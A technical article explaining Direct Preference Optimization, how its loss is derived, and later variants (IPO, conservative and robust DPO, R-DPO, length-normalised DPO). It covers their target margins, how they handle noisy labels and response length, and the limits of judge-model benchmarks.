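# Variants of Direct Preference Optimization as a Case of Hand-Crafted Loss Design

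## How DPO works and where its loss can be changed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a substitute for reinforcement learning, which was then the usual way to train on such judgements. DPO needs only a fixed dataset and one loss function, a formula that measures the model's error and that training tries to minimize. Within about two years, researchers had published dozens of variants that change part of this formula but still train directly on a fixed dataset. The formula is derived algebraically from the older reinforcement-learning pipeline, so this section explains that pipeline first.

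### The pipeline that DPO shortens

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write this probability as π(y|x). After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to imitate good responses written by people. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an excellent one, so the next stage uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked preferred (y_w, for "win") and the other rejected (y_l, for "lose").

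Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a response. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that the chance of one response winning depends on the difference between the two scores:

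P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chance, and DPO's derivation relies on this.

In the second step the policy learns to produce responses that score well without moving far from where it began:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

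Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The log-ratio of a response is log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy generates. The factor β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

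Because text comes in discrete tokens, this objective is not directly differentiable. The standard tool is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates fresh responses throughout training. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for this pipeline, against two for DPO. The saving mattered in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce the pipeline in the open and most "aligned" open models had gone through SFT only, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

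### From the objective to one loss

The objective has an exact solution. Moving the KL penalty inside the average leaves the policy to maximise the average of r − β log[π/π_ref]. Dividing by −β turns that into minimising the average of log[π/π_ref] − r/β, which is the log of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). That denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one, and the correction this adds to the objective, −log Z(x), does not depend on the policy. What is left is a KL divergence between the policy and the normalised denominator. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

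π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up according to its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better one 73% of their combined probability at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

The solution was known before DPO and had little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

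r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The second term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model looks only at the difference between their rewards, so the term that nobody can compute cancels. The difference that remains is β times the margin,

ρ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

that is, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The last step puts the policy in training where π_opt stood and fits it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

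DPO loss = −log σ(βρ), averaged over the preference pairs

Computing the DPO loss requires only the log-probabilities that two models assign to responses already in the dataset. DPO uses no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and every such family of rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). The proof requires that the reference model give every response some probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, restate that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy where the Bradley–Terry model holds. These results concern the end point of training, and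 Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the KL constraint binds the policy only there, not along the way. Real runs have finite data and stop early, so they may not reach that end point, and this problem motivates several of the later losses.

### What the loss does to one pair

The gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's weights, shows the mechanism:

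gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−βρ) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−βρ) is a weight that is near 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The weight seems to matter a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight, and on a summarisation task it produced little besides the word "when" repeated.

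At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. Suppose that after some steps the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The policy then assigns the preferred response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth. The margin ρ is 5, so at DPO's default β of 0.1, βρ is 0.5.

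| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin ρ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

In the bottom row, the policy has become less likely to write either response, and the preferred one has dropped to 37% of its original probability. The loss is still the same as in the row above, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, not on their level. The two responses share all of the model's weights and often much of their wording, so a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Lambert shows this in a run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens while the preferred response's log-probability drifts downward. Researchers call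 the effect likelihood displacement.

### The parts a designer can change

Written out like this, the loss comes apart into pieces, and each piece has attracted alternatives.

| Part | In DPO | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Score given to a response | β times the log-ratio | Average log-probability per token, in Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO); log-odds, in Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) |
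| Function applied to the margin | −log σ | Squared distance from a target, in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO); hinge, in Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) |
| Data format | Preference pairs | Single responses marked good or bad, in Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) |
| Reference model | Frozen SFT model | None, in SimPO and ORPO |
| Added terms | None | An SFT term, in ORPO; a required minimum lead, in SimPO; a correction for length, in R-DPO |

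The function is the easiest part to isolate. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) write a family of losses as f(βρ), where f can be any function that returns a number. With z = βρ, DPO uses −log σ(z), IPO uses (z − 1)² up to a rescaling of β, and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z). For the pair above, where z = 0.5, the three losses are 0.474, 0.25 and 0.5, and all three push the margin up. They differ once the policy separates the pair well. At a margin of 20, where z = 2, DPO's loss still pushes the margin up slightly, the hinge loss is flat and has no effect, and the squared loss pulls the margin back towards z = 1.

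A benchmark row marked "SLiC" may refer to either of two losses. The one Lu and colleagues call SLiC is a hinge on log-ratios. The one Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied to human feedback in *SLiC-HF* has no reference model in its ranking term. It compares plain log-probabilities and adds an ordinary SFT loss to keep the policy near its starting point, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains.

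Some changes affect how the loss depends on the two responses' scores, not just its shape. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two scores. KTO is a pointwise loss, which pushes each response's score up or down separately. Adding an SFT term also has a pointwise effect, since it raises the preferred response's probability regardless of what happens to the rejected one.

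Most changes also invalidate part of the derivation. If −log σ is replaced with another function, the loss is no longer a Bradley–Terry likelihood. Removing the reference model means the loss no longer derives from a KL-penalised objective. The changed loss is not necessarily worse in practice, but the theorem about DPO's end point no longer applies to it.

Other authors divide the design choices differently. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, single out the loss function, the policy that normalises the log-likelihoods, and the way developers sample the data. Raheja and Pochhi sort methods by preference model, regularisation and data. Both schemes treat the choice of data as much a design decision as the formula, though it is easy to overlook when comparing formulas. Methods also tend to change several parts at once. SimPO changes the score,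 drops the reference model and adds a required lead, so its benchmark result alone cannot show which change was responsible.

### Hand-crafted loss design and its yardsticks

A hand-crafted loss is one whose formula a researcher wrote from a derivation, an analogy or a diagnosis, rather than one found by automated search. Lu and colleagues describe the existing preference losses as "manually crafted" and argue that human creativity limits them.

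Researchers who design these losses usually follow a cycle. They diagnose a fault in an existing loss, write a formula that ought to remove it, train a few open models with the new formula and its rivals, and publish a paper built around the table of benchmark scores. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) followed this cycle in *SimPO*. They found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. They rewrote the score to match this average, which roughly guides generation, and compared nine losses on four combinations of model and training data.

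A higher score in a table of this kind means that a judge preferred the model's responses. It does not show that the diagnosed fault went away, or that this fault was what had limited the older loss. The researchers who propose a loss also run the methods it is compared with. Meng and colleagues report that tuning the settings was crucial for every method they tried, so a competing loss that received less tuning will look like a worse idea.

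Four benchmarks recur. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions and reports how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers the model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's own. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), uses 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. A judge model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and a GPT-4 judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems with short answers that a program can check without a judge model.

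Three of the four therefore depend on the preferences of one family of models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They also found that judge models can favour longer answers that add nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* had already reported that GPT-4, given a simple instruction, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so its experiments used an instruction that asked for concision instead.

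AlpacaEval corrects for response length with a length-controlled win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, and then set the length term to zero. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed, while the corrected rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

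The benchmarks also differ in how well they separate models. Among twenty leading models, Li and colleagues found that Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with confidence, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. Similarly, in the SimPO comparison with a Mistral 7B base model, the nine losses ranged from 9.8% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but only from 5.4 to 6.0 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. A 0.1-point lead on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

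### The main losses in order

- **May 2023:** Zhao and colleagues, at Google, published SLiC-HF. In the same month Rafailov and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published DPO.
- **Late 2023:** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, circulated IPO, which appeared in conference proceedings the next year. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO, which allows for wrong labels.
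- **Early 2024:** Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published KTO, and Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne published ORPO. Ryan Park and colleagues published R-DPO.
- **May 2024:** Meng and colleagues published SimPO.
- **June 2024:** Lu and colleagues published DiscoPOP, a loss that GPT-4 proposed during an automated search.

Lambert sums up the sequence as most people in the field would, writing that "Each variant tweaks the loss to fix a limitation". The stronger claim that each loss fixed a failure someone had already observed needs to be tested. SLiC-HF cannot have been a fix for DPO, since the two came out in the same month. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reached their objection to DPO through theory and supported it with small constructed examples, not with failures observed in a language model. For every other loss on the list, we still need to ask whether anyone had seen the failure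 before the formula appeared, and whether the formula then removed it.

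## Case histories: losses made against overfitting and wrong labels

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) began with a theoretical argument. In October 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived the policy that DPO would reach if training ran to completion, and found that β has no influence on it for some data. Conservative DPO and robust DPO instead address the possibility that annotators marked the wrong response as preferred in some of the pairs. These two methods change the gradient in opposite directions, although all three are often grouped under "robustness".

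### The argument about deterministic preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote down a general objective, which they called ΨPO:

maximise the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a response from the policy in training, and y′ is a response from the behaviour policy μ, the model that generated the responses in the dataset. p(y beats y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and it sets how much each gain in win probability is worth. τ has the same role as β in DPO.

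Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy as ΨPO with Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning. This function is very steep when q, the win probability, is close to 1. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite.

If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so y′ gets a probability of zero for every finite β. Raising β to keep the policy closer to the reference model would therefore not change the optimum.

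The argument requires only that the judgements of a pair in the dataset be unanimous, even though unanimity among people may be rare. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take a pair in which the better response has a true probability of 0.8 of being preferred. Three independent judgements will all favour that response 51% of the time (0.8 cubed), and the data then look the same as if people always preferred it. With a single judgement per pair, which is common in preference datasets, every pair looks certain.

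An early reader asked on the Hugging Face discussion page for the paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues whether deterministic preferences were "an academic concern" or something to expect in real data, such as Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model responses with ratings from GPT-4. Someone replied that people often train on a fixed dataset, where the preferred response in each pair never changes. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, similarly observe that each prompt appears only once or a few times, which makes the true preference probability hard to estimate.

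So the recorded preferences are nearly always deterministic, whatever the true ones are. Whether this does any harm depends on how the policy generalises and how long it is trained. If it memorises each pair, it can follow every label towards an infinite margin, but if it treats similar pairs alike, it has to average over their conflicting labels, and the average has a finite optimum. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves the equation for a single isolated pair and finds that DPO's margin grows with the logarithm of training time. At β = 0.1, each doubling of training eventually adds about 7 to the margin. The margin may therefore still be moderate when the developer stops training, even if the optimum is infinite.

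### Why a separate reward model might escape

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so in theory it has the same fault. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it escapes in practice because the reward model underfits. If one response is certain to be preferred, the ideal reward difference is infinite, but developers regularise reward models, so the fitted difference is finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. If the reward model puts the preferred response 4 points ahead, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 55 at β = 1, but by only 2.7 at β = 4. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

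On this account, RLHF is safer because it does not reach its own optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point to earlier RLHF work where regularising the reward model was important, but they did not train a reward model to test the idea. They also concede that stopping early gives DPO some of the same protection.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings back the explicit reward model and trains the policy on its scores, a procedure known as distillation. The method performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. This fits the claim that a reward model is useful, though biased data are a different problem from unanimous labels.

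### Deriving the IPO loss

IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. Raising the win probability from 50% to 60% increases Ψ by 0.1, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ by only 0.009. Even a certain win has a value of only 1, so the KL penalty can always counteract it.

The algebra that gave DPO its best policy also applies here. For any two responses, the margin between them under the best policy is

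ρ(y, y′) = [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)] / τ

where p(y beats μ) is the average chance that y beats a response from the behaviour policy. One can therefore train a policy by penalising the squared difference between the two sides. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this squared error has a single minimum if the behaviour policy and the reference model can produce the same set of responses.

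The two win probabilities on the right-hand side are unknown, but the label, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost, can replace their difference. Averaged over the data, the squared error computed with the label differs from the one computed with the true difference only by a constant. The proof assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same policy, so it does not cover a dataset that always compares one model's answers with another's.

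Each preference pair then enters the average twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the margin should be 1/τ. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the margin should be 0. The two terms combine into one square:

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

IPO loss = (ρ − 1/(2τ))², averaged over the preference pairs

The target is halfway between 0 and 1/τ. At τ = 0.1 it is 5, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one should be e⁵, or about 148, times as high under the policy as under the reference model. If the margin goes past 5, the gradient pulls it back. The derivation does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

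IPO applies the same target to every pair, whether the preferred response is far better or barely better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target because it strengthens the training signal on hard pairs, where the true difference is small, and weakens it on easy pairs, where the difference is large. The opposite weighting would make more sense if hard pairs contain the most labelling errors.

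### The evidence offered for IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed actions without a prompt. In the simplest case there are two actions, the reference model gives each 50%, and one always wins. The best IPO policy, which can be calculated exactly, chooses the winner 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. The best DPO policy chooses it every time at all three settings.

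Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on sampled comparisons. Each policy had three actions and three parameters, and they ran each setting ten times for 18,000 steps. When one action beat both others, DPO drove its probability to 1 for every τ they tried. When an action never won, DPO drove its probability to 0. IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. They considered the never-winning action the more realistic danger, since a small dataset will contain many responses that never win. In a language-model dataset with one label per pair, this usually describes every rejected response.

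The experiments show that the algebra is right and that gradient descent can reach the optimum it predicts. They are weak evidence about language models, because a policy with only three numbers can easily reach that optimum in 18,000 steps. The paper leaves tests on language models to future work, although it calls the small experiments "sufficient to prove" IPO's advantage on sampled preferences. Later studies measured the predicted fault in large models. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that DPO's margins were still growing while IPO's stayed near 5.

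### Conservative DPO

The second worry, about wrong labels, had more evidence behind it. Developers of RLHF systems had reported for years that annotators disagree and make mistakes. It was less clear how much the mistakes hurt DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) acknowledge in *Provably Robust DPO* that both RLHF and DPO tolerate noisy labels in some settings.

Eric Mitchell's 2023 note, *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO*, proposed conservative DPO. It borrows label smoothing, an established technique for training classifiers. The developer assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, and trains on a weighted sum of the loss for the recorded order and the loss for the reversed order. As Chowdhury and colleagues write it,

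conservative DPO loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βρ) − ε log σ(−βρ)

With ε = 0.1, the policy learns that the preferred response would win 90% of the time, not 100%. The gradient has the same form as DPO's, but the weight on each pair changes from σ(−βρ) to σ(−βρ) − ε. That weight reaches zero at

ρ = (1/β) · log[(1 − ε)/ε]

and turns negative beyond it. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target margin is 22. The pull back towards the target is weak, because the weight can never fall below −ε. IPO's pull grows in proportion to the distance.

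A target of 22 is conservative compared with an infinite one, but it still allows the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. For responses of a few hundred tokens, this is less extreme than it sounds, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat preference training as classification and show that IPO, like conservative DPO, uses soft labels. IPO gives the preferred response a win probability of σ(1/2), or 62%, and replaces the usual logistic loss with a squared error. They argue that IPO preserves the KL penalty "merely because" its labels are soft, and that conservative DPO preserves it too. The equations support this for the target, since conservative DPO with ε = 0.38 would aim at the same margin of 5 as IPO. Smoothing the labels in the original loss was therefore enough to avoid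 an infinite target, without a new general objective.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO is biased. They assume that each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε, below one half. Under this assumption the average of the conservative loss over noisy labels differs from the DPO loss on correct labels. They looked for a loss whose average would match, and arrived at

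robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L(recorded order) − ε · L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. The important change is the minus sign. Conservative DPO adds the loss for the reversed order, and robust DPO subtracts it.

Subtraction works because the robust loss, averaged over right and wrong labels, equals the DPO loss on the pair in its true order. Let a be the DPO loss on a pair in its true order and b the loss in the wrong order. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)a − εb]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is wrong and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)b − εa]/(1 − 2ε). In the weighted average the terms in b cancel, leaving a · [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals a.

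Random label flips shrink every preference probability towards 50%. Robust DPO reverses this shrinkage, whereas conservative DPO shrinks the probabilities again. Robust DPO's gradient weight is σ(−βρ) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which at ε = 0.1 is 0.125 above DPO's and never reaches zero. The larger weight means that a correct label moves the policy further in the right direction and a flipped label moves it further in the wrong one. Since most labels are correct, the net movement is in the right direction.

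Chowdhury and colleagues bound the gap between the policy trained with robust DPO and the best policy, assuming that log-probabilities are a linear function of fixed features and that the SFT model covers those features well. To reach the same bound, robust DPO on noisy labels needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, or about 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as much at 40%. The theory treats ε as known, but in practice developers have to tune it.

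### The target margins side by side

The table sets τ, β and ε to 0.1. The middle column applies to a pair that annotators always label the same way. The last column applies to a pair with many labels, 10% of them reversed, or equally to a group of pairs that the policy cannot tell apart. Xu and colleagues give closed-form expressions for DPO and IPO in both cases, and the other entries follow from the gradient weights above.

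| Loss | All labels agree | 10% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No finite target | 22 |
| IPO | 5 | 4 |
| Conservative DPO | 22 | 15 |
| Robust DPO | No finite target | No finite target |

Noisy labels give DPO the same finite target for the margin that smoothing gives conservative DPO, so some label noise acts as regularisation. Robust DPO removes this regularisation along with the noise. It is more prone than DPO to the overfitting that IPO was meant to prevent when a pair's labels are unanimous, because its loss falls without limit as the margin grows. These losses therefore make conflicting corrections for a developer who worries about both overfitting and wrong labels.

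How a library implements a loss can matter as much as which loss is chosen. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source training library, lists conservative DPO, robust DPO and IPO as options. One setting, label_smoothing, controls ε for the first two, although they use it with opposite signs. The library averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response for IPO but sums them for DPO. If both responses are 200 tokens long, a target of 5 per token is equivalent to a target of 1,000 for the whole response, which is a much looser constraint than a whole-response target of 5.

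### Tests with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of film reviews and trained it to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they knew the correct label for every pair. They discarded pairs with nearly equal rewards, kept 10,000 for training, and then flipped each label with 40% probability. The table shows the average reward after 1,000 training steps.

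| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

Robust DPO recovered everything lost to the flipped labels. Conservative DPO, which was designed for wrong labels, and IPO both ended with lower scores than unmodified DPO. DPO's score was unstable, falling to 0.72 at step 400 before recovering. The test strongly favours robust DPO because the noise is exactly the kind its derivation assumes, at a rate far above the 10% that the same researchers assumed for dialogue.

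On Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each method raised the SFT model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. With Llama 2 7B, DPO raised it by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%.

Conservative DPO also did worse than DPO in a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Smoothing lowered all three models' accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions, by about one point on average. Both groups were promoting a rival loss. Still, smoothing with a fixed ε did not improve on plain DPO in any of these tests, which counts against the intuition that trusting every label a little less must be safer.

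Huang and colleagues justify smoothing differently, with an argument that holds even if no label is wrong. A single label is a noisy estimate of the true preference probability, and smoothing makes the gradient less variable but adds some bias. For a pair with a true preference probability of 0.8, they calculate that ε = 0.32 minimizes the gradient's expected squared error. The best ε is zero when the preference is certain and one half when the pair is tied, so no single value suits a whole dataset.

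### Later variants

Most later work drops the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues adjust ε during training. They group pairs by the policy's confidence, count how often its predictions in each group disagree with the labels, and smooth labels more heavily in groups with more disagreement. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) varies the required margin from pair to pair, which in effect smooths ambiguous pairs more. It presents this as an adaptive version of robust DPO, but the formula it gives under that name adds the reversed loss, as conservative DPO does.

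*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels that record how strongly one response is preferred. It raises the further objection to conservative DPO that a policy can match the recorded preference probabilities accurately and still put its highest probability on a low-reward response.

Other researchers plan for the worst case. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced Dr. DPO, which optimises against unfavourable assumptions about which pairs are in the wrong order. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the preference probability alone. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability, such as a share of votes, and trains on the least favourable value within a range around it. The range is widest near 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. A single yes-or-no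 label per pair puts the estimate at 0% or 100%, so DPO-PRO is then identical to DPO and offers no protection in the situation that motivated IPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which reintroduces Mitchell's ε.

Kim and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback are mixed. With 30% of preferences flipped, a reward model scored Dr. DPO's responses above those in the dataset 29.1% of the time, against 28.2% for DPO and 27.8% for the best setting of DPO-PRO. With 60% flipped, DPO-PRO led, with 24.1% against DPO's 21.8%. Most of the labels are wrong in that case, so DPO-PRO may have led only because it learned less from them.

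Two methods from 2026 weight each pair's loss without otherwise changing it. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the loss accordingly. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model on a portion of the human labels, use it to label the remaining pairs, and multiply each pair's loss by the small model's confidence. They apply the same weights to DPO, IPO and robust DPO. Weighted DPO with human labels for 20% of the data outperformed ordinary DPO trained on all the human labels, although they ran each experiment only once.

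## Case histories: losses made against growing response length

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer responses than the models they started from. Researchers had already documented this growth in RLHF, and they use the term "length exploitation" when a model wins comparisons by writing longer responses rather than better ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of the problem in DPO. At the time, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used DPO in their training.

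### How much longer the responses get

Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets of human judgements, Anthropic's dialogue data and summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Lower values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

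A gap of three or four tokens seems too small to explain a doubling in length. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on responses the trained policy wrote. The policy seems to have learned a weak association from the data and extended it to lengths no annotator had judged. Raheja and Pochhi give a simpler account, in which DPO's gradient encourages verbosity whenever preferred responses are systematically longer. Their account predicts that responses will get longer, but not by how much.

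### R-DPO

R-DPO, the remedy from the same study, begins one step before the DPO loss, in the reinforcement-learning objective. Park and colleagues charge the policy a price α for every token:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The algebra that produced DPO still applies, and it gives

R-DPO loss = −log σ(βρ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)), averaged over the preference pairs

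The length term acts as a penalty despite its plus sign because it makes the policy learn most from pairs in which people chose the shorter response. Suppose α is 0.01, the value that Park and colleagues used for dialogue, and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length term is then +1, which lowers the weight on the pair's gradient at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.27, as if length had already explained part of the annotator's choice. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

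The R-DPO models wrote only slightly longer answers than the SFT model. With GPT-4 as the judge, their win rates did not differ significantly from DPO's at the same β. The advertised improvement of up to 20% comes from comparing R-DPO at a low β with DPO at a high β (0.5), which also keeps answers short. At the same average length, R-DPO beat this version of DPO by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. So a per-token penalty restrains length with less loss of quality than a stronger KL penalty does.

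Park and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the win rate on dialogue peaked after a few hundred steps in the original DPO experiments. They suggest that DPO first exploits the judge's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. In their own DPO run, the win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), when answers had almost doubled in length. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long.

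R-DPO fits the pattern of "one failure, one patch" better than IPO or conservative DPO does. Its designers measured the growth in response length in trained language models, added a loss term to counter it, and measured again. The evidence is still narrow, covering one model size and two datasets. Even when training included the length term, the implicit reward remained correlated with length on the policy's own answers.

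### Length-normalised DPO

Another remedy divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

score = (β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

DPO sums the log-ratio over all tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a response of 100 tokens gains 2 and a response of 300 tokens gains 6. Dividing each sum by the response's length makes both gains 0.02, but these smaller values require a larger β. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a one-billion-parameter model, uses β = 5 and explains that a summed score partly reflects length rather than quality. For two responses of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to β = 0.025 in ordinary DPO.

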